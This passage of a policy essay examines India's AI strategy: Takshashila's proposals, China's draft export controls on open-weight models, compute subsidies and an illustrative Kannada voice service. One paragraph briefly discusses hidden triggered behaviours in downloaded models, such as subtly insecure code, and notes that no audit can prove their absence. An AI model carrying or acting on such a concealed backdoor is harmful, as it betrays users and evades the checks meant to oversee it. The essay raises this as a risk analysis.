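- **Lock-in.** Foreign developers must rely on Chinese cloud services so heavily that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped. The authors expect this to take another 12 to 18 months.
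- **Commoditisation.** Open models from other countries must be good enough to hold down American prices without China's help, so that further Chinese releases achieve little. This is the condition they are least sure about.

Even then, restriction could backfire, depending on the "compensation delay", the time other labs need to match whatever China withholds. China loses users and gains nothing if they need only a few months, but it gains bargaining power if they need 12 to 18 months, especially over developing countries that have built on its models.

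The third condition fits badly with this. Once other countries' open models are strong enough to keep American prices down, they can also replace most of what China withholds, so the delay will be short. A government that wants leverage should therefore act before the third condition is met, but the paper's late date depends on the government waiting until then.

Kotasthane and colleagues forecast that graduated restrictions would most likely begin in late 2028. China might release weights six months after the paid version, or require licences for models above a certain size or capability. Labs might publish weights without the parts that let a model use tools or process images. WAICO members might get better access than other countries.

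Two weeks earlier, Kotasthane's *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last* (2026) had predicted export controls on frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028. He called the prediction falsifiable and counted licensing requirements as a form of export control. The August paper doesn't explain why it gives a later date.

### The export order of October 2026

Well before either date, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. Of these, 23 relate to AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, according to *China won't stop its AI from going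 global* (2026).

The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that companies must register specified exports in advance while the final catalogue is pending. The "order" Takshashila's researchers refer to is therefore a draft list plus a registration requirement.

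A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV explained that the proposed export controls don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app, even if the model is on the control list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on servers abroad.

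This is awkward for India because the draft would give the Chinese government a say over downloads of open-weight models, the kind of access that leaves foreigners least dependent on Chinese companies. The draft exempts the kind that leaves them most dependent. In July, Kotasthane had advised India to avoid depending on Chinese chips but to stay open to any open-weight model, because an Indian user can download the weights and never deal with a Chinese company.

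So far, China has allowed companies to release their models. On 22 October the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. It also assured companies that they can continue commercialising "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The weights of GLM-5.3 also became public while the draft was pending. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models but is making clear that it can. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, which covers the closed-door talks that began in June, describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The current requirement is towards the lighter end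 of that range.

The August paper was right to expect a graduated measure aimed at weights rather than paid services. Its timing was off by two years, though late 2028 could still prove right if only an actual refusal counts as a restriction. Its reasoning is a bigger problem, because only the first of its three conditions was close to being met. The paper argued that Beijing couldn't manage hundreds of labs, but a registration rule applies to all of them at once, and by the paper's own count, 820 language models were already registered with China's internet regulator. The items on malicious code and vulnerabilities also suggest that security was a motive, as it was for the American order in June, and a government worried about hacking has no reason to wait for lock-in.

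Kotasthane's July prediction looks better. It will have been right if the final catalogue requires licences to export the weights of frontier models and takes effect before 2028.

The October draft also covers some solar technologies, which complicates the paper's comparison between solar panels and open models. The paper argues that China never restricted panel exports because it profits when other countries install them, and that the same logic favours open models. But China can go on selling panels while keeping the knowledge of how to make them, just as it can sell access to models while keeping the weights.

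The Takshashila Institution's AI page lists four responses to the order, two by Reddy and two by Arindam Goswami. Reddy published a blog post within two days, then a column in The Indian Express titled "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall". DeepSeek and MiniMax were cleared two days after the column, which fits its description of the order as a switch.

Goswami's first post is titled "You cannot embargo a download". That is true of weights people have already copied, which no government can recall, but a developer can still decline to release the next model. The August paper had made the same distinction, noting that nobody can trace weights as they can chips, so any control has to come at release. In the title of the second post, from 18 November, Goswami advises readers to "ignore the list, watch the registration requirement". This is sensible for an Indian company, because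 the list was only a draft in October and registration already applied.

Kotasthane wrote in July that a Chinese company wanting to invest in rare earths in India faces layers of licences and most likely won't get approval. China can't easily deny a publicly released model to one country, since anyone elsewhere could pass on a copy, but it could deny Indian companies a commercial licence or technical support.

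### What a download secures

A company that downloads a model can keep its copy and its data in India, and can also change how the model behaves. *Act now to secure India's access to the latest AI models* (Matthan, 2025) gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI search company. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek to remove the model's China-specific bias, so that users got honest answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Customers of DeepSeek's own API couldn't do this.

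The copy doesn't improve, though. Kotasthane and colleagues put Chinese models about six months behind the American frontier. If China stopped releasing weights and other labs took 12 to 18 months to catch up, an Indian company that kept its old copy could fall 18 to 24 months behind. That might not matter much for a customer service chatbot, but it would for a company that sells AI. Reddy has suggested that Indian providers could host Chinese open-weight models for foreign firms that won't use Chinese servers, a business that would need a steady supply of new models. Sarvam's Token Factory already does something similar for Indian customers.

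Downloading an open-weight model gives India the product of somebody else's stock of chips, but India still has to provide what the paper calls the flow, the computing power needed to run the model. The paper puts the fleets that serve users at OpenAI and Meta near or above a million GPUs, compared with the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000. Running a Chinese model in India also still requires American hardware.

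Buyers also have to trust what is inside the weights. Reddy (2026), in *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, asked GLM 5.2 three political questions. On the developer's own chat service, asking whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre returned a blank, asking whether Taiwan is a country triggered a security warning, and asking for criticism of China's leaders produced official messaging. He then sent the same questions through OpenRouter, which passed them to companies hosting the model outside China, and got detailed answers to all three. He inferred that the censorship is probably in the software around the model and not in its weights.

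Reddy ran each question only once and calls the results indicative. Other evidence suggests that the results don't apply to every Chinese model. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares answers to 145 political questions and finds substantially more refusals and inaccurate answers from Chinese models than from others. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash refused sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China. Such bias is at least visible, and an Indian company can test for it and try to train it out, as Perplexity did.

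Reddy thinks the bigger practical worry for most users may be a hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered, such as writing subtly insecure code. Moving the model to an Indian server wouldn't remove it. He points out that the risk isn't unique to Chinese labs, and that nobody can prove such a behaviour is absent while the training data stay closed. The auditors that the Takshashila team wanted India to train could find some of these behaviours, but they couldn't certify that a model has none.

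## What does Takshashila want India to do?

Takshashila's researchers want India to use both American and Chinese models, so that neither government alone can cut it off, and to build its own strength in a few parts of the industry. They call this *atmashakti*, roughly "one's own strength". The word recalls Atmanirbhar Bharat ("self-reliant India"), the government's slogan since 2020, but the idea is narrower, because self-reliance would mean trying to make whatever other countries might deny India.

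The researchers pick four areas: applications, data, designing chips that run models on local devices, and fine-tuning existing models for particular fields. Pre-training isn't on the list, although in its 2025 post on sovereignty the team also wanted a basic capability in models.

### Applications and the data behind them

In his March 2026 post for the Takshashila Institution, Bharath Reddy argues that the government should buy AI applications for agriculture, healthcare and education, which are the IndiaAI Mission's priorities. These sectors serve huge numbers of people who can't pay much, so he expects companies that chase revenue to ignore them. He wants government procurement to create the missing demand.

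Reddy's example is an app that identifies a crop pest from a farmer's photograph and suggests a remedy. A specialised model trained on local soils, weather and crop diseases makes the diagnosis. A small language model only translates, so that the farmer can use her own language. Reddy considers large language models impractical for running such services at scale.

That last claim already looks doubtful on cost. Sarvam charges Rs 25 per million output tokens for its upgraded 105B model, so generating a million answers of 300 tokens each would cost Rs 7,500, or less than $90. Speech processing and input tokens would add to the bill, but not enough to rule out a large model. Poor connectivity is a better reason to prefer a small model, which can run offline on a phone.

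Reddy's main point still holds, because he thinks the bottleneck is data. Many of the datasets don't exist, and researchers, specialists and the communities concerned would have to work together to make them. Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026) offers some support from a survey of 308 stakeholders by The Dialogue, another Indian think tank. The survey found that a shortage of skilled people and a lack of standardised data hold the industry back more than market concentration does. This finding is partly awkward for Takshashila, whose researchers have worried a good deal about a few companies dominating AI.

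Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, builds on Reddy's calculation that computing gets over 40 per cent of the mission's budget, and judges subsidies by whether the thing they fund would happen without public money. Computing gets cheaper every year whatever India does, and a GPU bought today will be close to scrap in about eight years, but nobody abroad is going to record India's hundreds of smaller languages. The argument is good on price, but a falling world price helps India only while other countries let it buy.

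Funding a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, either. Reddy observes that developers overlook many strong open-source models from universities because the models are hard to find and deploy, and he wants the government to fix this for those it has funded. He also wants the government to support open-source tools that let developers switch between AI providers.

Procurement has a bad history in India, though. An opinion article in ThePrint notes that industries sheltered from foreign competition after Independence stopped improving, and warns against companies that survive only because the state keeps buying from them. It recommends limiting support to areas where India can compete and setting a fixed end date. Takshashila's programme already limits support in this way, but it would be stronger with an end date.

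### Chips for local devices

Takshashila's interest in inference chips goes back to 2023, when its paper *AI Race Must Not Overlook AI Hardware* argued that they cost little and require less technology, intellectual property and manufacturing capacity than training chips. It recommends that the government prioritise a factory for them, perhaps with a private partner, and fund open-source chip designs to avoid proprietary ones. Prasad and Sahu (2024), in *A Primer on AI Chips*, argue that running AI near the user instead of in a distant data centre shortens delays and improves privacy.

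Atmashakti's plan includes designing these chips but not building a factory to make them. That saves a great deal of money, but an Indian company would still need someone else to manufacture its designs. Krutrim, the best-known Indian start-up to try designing AI chips, paused the work in late 2025. One company's pause doesn't prove that others would fail, but success looks further off in chip design than in the other three segments.

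### How many chips India can get, and who uses them

For a few months in 2025, the US government seemed set to limit how much computing power India could have. The AI diffusion framework, the export rule that put India in a second tier, set a basic cap of about 50,000 advanced GPUs per country through 2027, with separate allowances for approved data-centre operators. The Takshashila Institution published one blog post on the cap and another when the Trump administration repealed the rule. The mission's 38,000 GPUs would have fitted under the cap, though private buyers would have drawn on the same allowance. India now faces no such cap, but the US government could set a new one.

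So far India has had more trouble using chips than getting them. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published on 27 October 2026, describes a data-centre boom that depends on a 20-year tax holiday and on state governments' concessions on land, power and duties. It finds that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it, and that much of the domestic capacity is idle despite subsidised prices. The mission offers GPUs at about Rs 65 (around 75 US cents) an hour.

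Chips can sit idle while people who want them go without. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis of 304 approvals on the mission's computing portal up to 8 October 2026. Of Rs 1,275 crore in committed subsidies, Rs 1,058 crore went to companies and institutions building foundation models. Researchers, students and fellows got about Rs 10 crore, and at least one of them received only Rs 18. Government departments and public companies got 12.5 per cent. That leaves less than 4 per cent for everyone else, which presumably includes most start-ups that build applications.

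These figures support Takshashila's case better than the old complaint about the size of the computing budget does. Halfway through its five years, the mission has committed only 28 per cent of the money it set aside for computing, so the money isn't running out. But about 83 per cent of the committed subsidies go to the one activity that atmashakti leaves out. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame allocation by committee. A simpler rule for small users would cost very little.

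Arindam Goswami has continued to press in print for wider use of AI. His February column in The Hindu was headlined "AI's next investment cycle belongs to applications", according to the Takshashila Institution's *News* page. In October, The Indian Express published his column "India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results". On the day Rhodium's report came out, he published a blog post titled "AI infrastructure development is not the same as AI diffusion". Four weeks earlier, Reddy and Rijesh Panicker had published a discussion document devoted to diffusion.

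Reddy's March post implies that diffusion should be judged by whether AI reaches farms, clinics and schools that can't pay for it. The number of chatbot users and the number of chips are both poor measures of that. If diffusion just means that many people use AI, India has largely achieved it, with 330 million monthly ChatGPT users and no help from the mission. Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan rejects that measure, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026).

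### An illustration: a Kannada voice service

Suppose the government of Karnataka wants a telephone line that answers questions in Kannada about pensions, crop prices and state schemes. Takshashila hasn't proposed this example. The service would have to turn speech into text, look up the right record, compose an answer and speak it.

Under Takshashila's programme, the state would get the chips from abroad and probably the language model too, by downloading Google's Gemma or a Chinese model. Its programmers might also use a proprietary American model to write the software. Losing access to that model would slow them down, but callers wouldn't notice.

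The state would build everything specific to Karnataka. It would need recordings of Kannada from different districts, over bad phone lines and with English words mixed in. It would also need accurate records of its own schemes and a few thousand test questions with checked answers. Engineers would then fine-tune the model on this material. Renting eight GPUs for a week at the mission's rate costs about Rs 87,000, or $1,000. Keeping them for a year to run a modest service costs about Rs 46 lakh (4.6 million rupees, a little over $50,000). Collecting and checking the speech would almost certainly cost more than the computing, because people have to do it.

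The state can also use the test questions to choose a model. If BharatGen's model answers them better than a foreign one, the state should choose it for that reason, so it doesn't need a rule in favour of Indian models.

If the phone line had depended on Anthropic's Fable 5, it would have stopped working when it lost access on 12 June 2026, unless the engineers had already tested a replacement. If China stops releasing weights, the downloaded copy will keep working but fall behind newer models. The state can then switch to another open-weight model. The fine-tuned weights won't carry over, but the engineers can reuse the recordings and test questions to fine-tune the new model.

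Chips are harder to replace than models. If the US government restricted sales, the machines already in Karnataka would keep running, but the state couldn't expand the service or keep replacing broken parts for long. China is the obvious second source, but Pranay Kotasthane has advised India not to depend on Chinese chips. Takshashila's programme therefore hardly spreads the risk at all for hardware, although it does so well for models.

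An Indian supplier can fail too. Krutrim's assistant, for example, went offline. The principle of "public money, public code" is useful in such cases, because a state that has the data, the code and the fine-tuned weights can give them to another contractor.

### Can India learn to train models without training them?

Atmashakti is one alternative to building everything. Palit and Kaur proposed another, a tiered mix of building and adapting, in March 2026, the same month as Reddy's post. The two approaches overlap because Reddy also expects India to use some Indian models, but they differ on whether building models should be a permanent part of the plan.

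Adapting an existing model is clearly enough for the Kannada line. It may not be enough for a military or power-grid system, because a downloaded model could still contain hidden unwanted behaviour, whereas a developer who trains from scratch at least knows what went in. A tier of Indian-built models for such uses would be worth having even if they were weaker than foreign ones, but Takshashila's four segments don't include one.

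A deeper objection is that people learn to train models only by training them. If India spends ten years fine-tuning other countries' models, it may have nobody who can pre-train one when it can no longer download them. Debjani Ghosh, a former president of the IT industry association Nasscom, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that India needs both frontier research and diffusion, including the means to turn its own data into intelligence, and that choosing between the two is the wrong debate.

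Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, draws a related lesson from semiconductors. He wants India to ask what the world needs rather than what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. This is close to the Takshashila team's argument that India should become too useful to cut off. Applications are a weak way to do that, though, because the infrastructure's owner can usually do without any one of them. Of the four segments, chip design fits Bhandari's question best.

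Fine-tuning teaches engineers to prepare data, judge answers and run reinforcement learning, but not to choose a mixture of trillions of tokens of training data or keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Sarvam's history partly supports both sides. Sarvam began by adapting Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, so adapting can be a first step, but the next year it trained a small model from scratch, well before its 30B and 105B models.

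Practice is cheap: training a model with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $33,000. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the run would need 2.4 × 10²² operations. An H100 GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 16,700 hours, at $2 an hour. The roughly $11 million of public money behind Sarvam's two models would pay for more than 300 such runs.

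Small runs can't teach everything, especially how to manage a cluster of 4,096 GPUs, but they cover the whole process from raw text to finished model. University groups could afford them if the portal were open to them. The objection is a good reason to add regular, modest pre-training to atmashakti, but a much weaker reason to pay for a trillion-parameter model.

### What Sarvam's move into foreign models tells each side

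Sarvam's decision in November 2026 to serve open-weight models, several of them Chinese, gave both sides an argument. Takshashila can point out that India's leading model developer saw a business in running other developers' models. Sarvam's Token Factory offers American, Chinese and Indian models in one catalogue and lets customers switch between them, which is very nearly what Reddy had asked for in March. The catalogue also puts Sarvam's own 105B model in front of developers who might never have looked for it.

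Supporters of building can reply that Sarvam could set up such a service partly because it had spent years training and running models. Income from the service could also help pay for the larger model it plans. And if Chinese companies stop releasing weights, Sarvam will still have its own model to sell, unlike a company that only hosts others' models. The value of these advantages depends on how many customers the service attracts, and it is only weeks old.

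Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should be accountable for what it was meant to develop, but they think the argument over Sarvam leaves out a larger problem, which is that India has few companies making the libraries, data banks and security products an AI industry needs. They report that prompts and answers stolen from inference providers now sell on underground markets for around $1,000 a terabyte. Some contain passwords for code repositories or the internal addresses of banks' core systems. India has no mature security standard for inference providers.

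Having Indian companies host foreign models keeps the data under Indian law, but a careless host could still leak it. In 2025 the Takshashila team called for people who can audit AI systems, but the call focused on foreign technology. Karnataka would also need these auditors to check that an Indian host deletes what callers say about their pensions.
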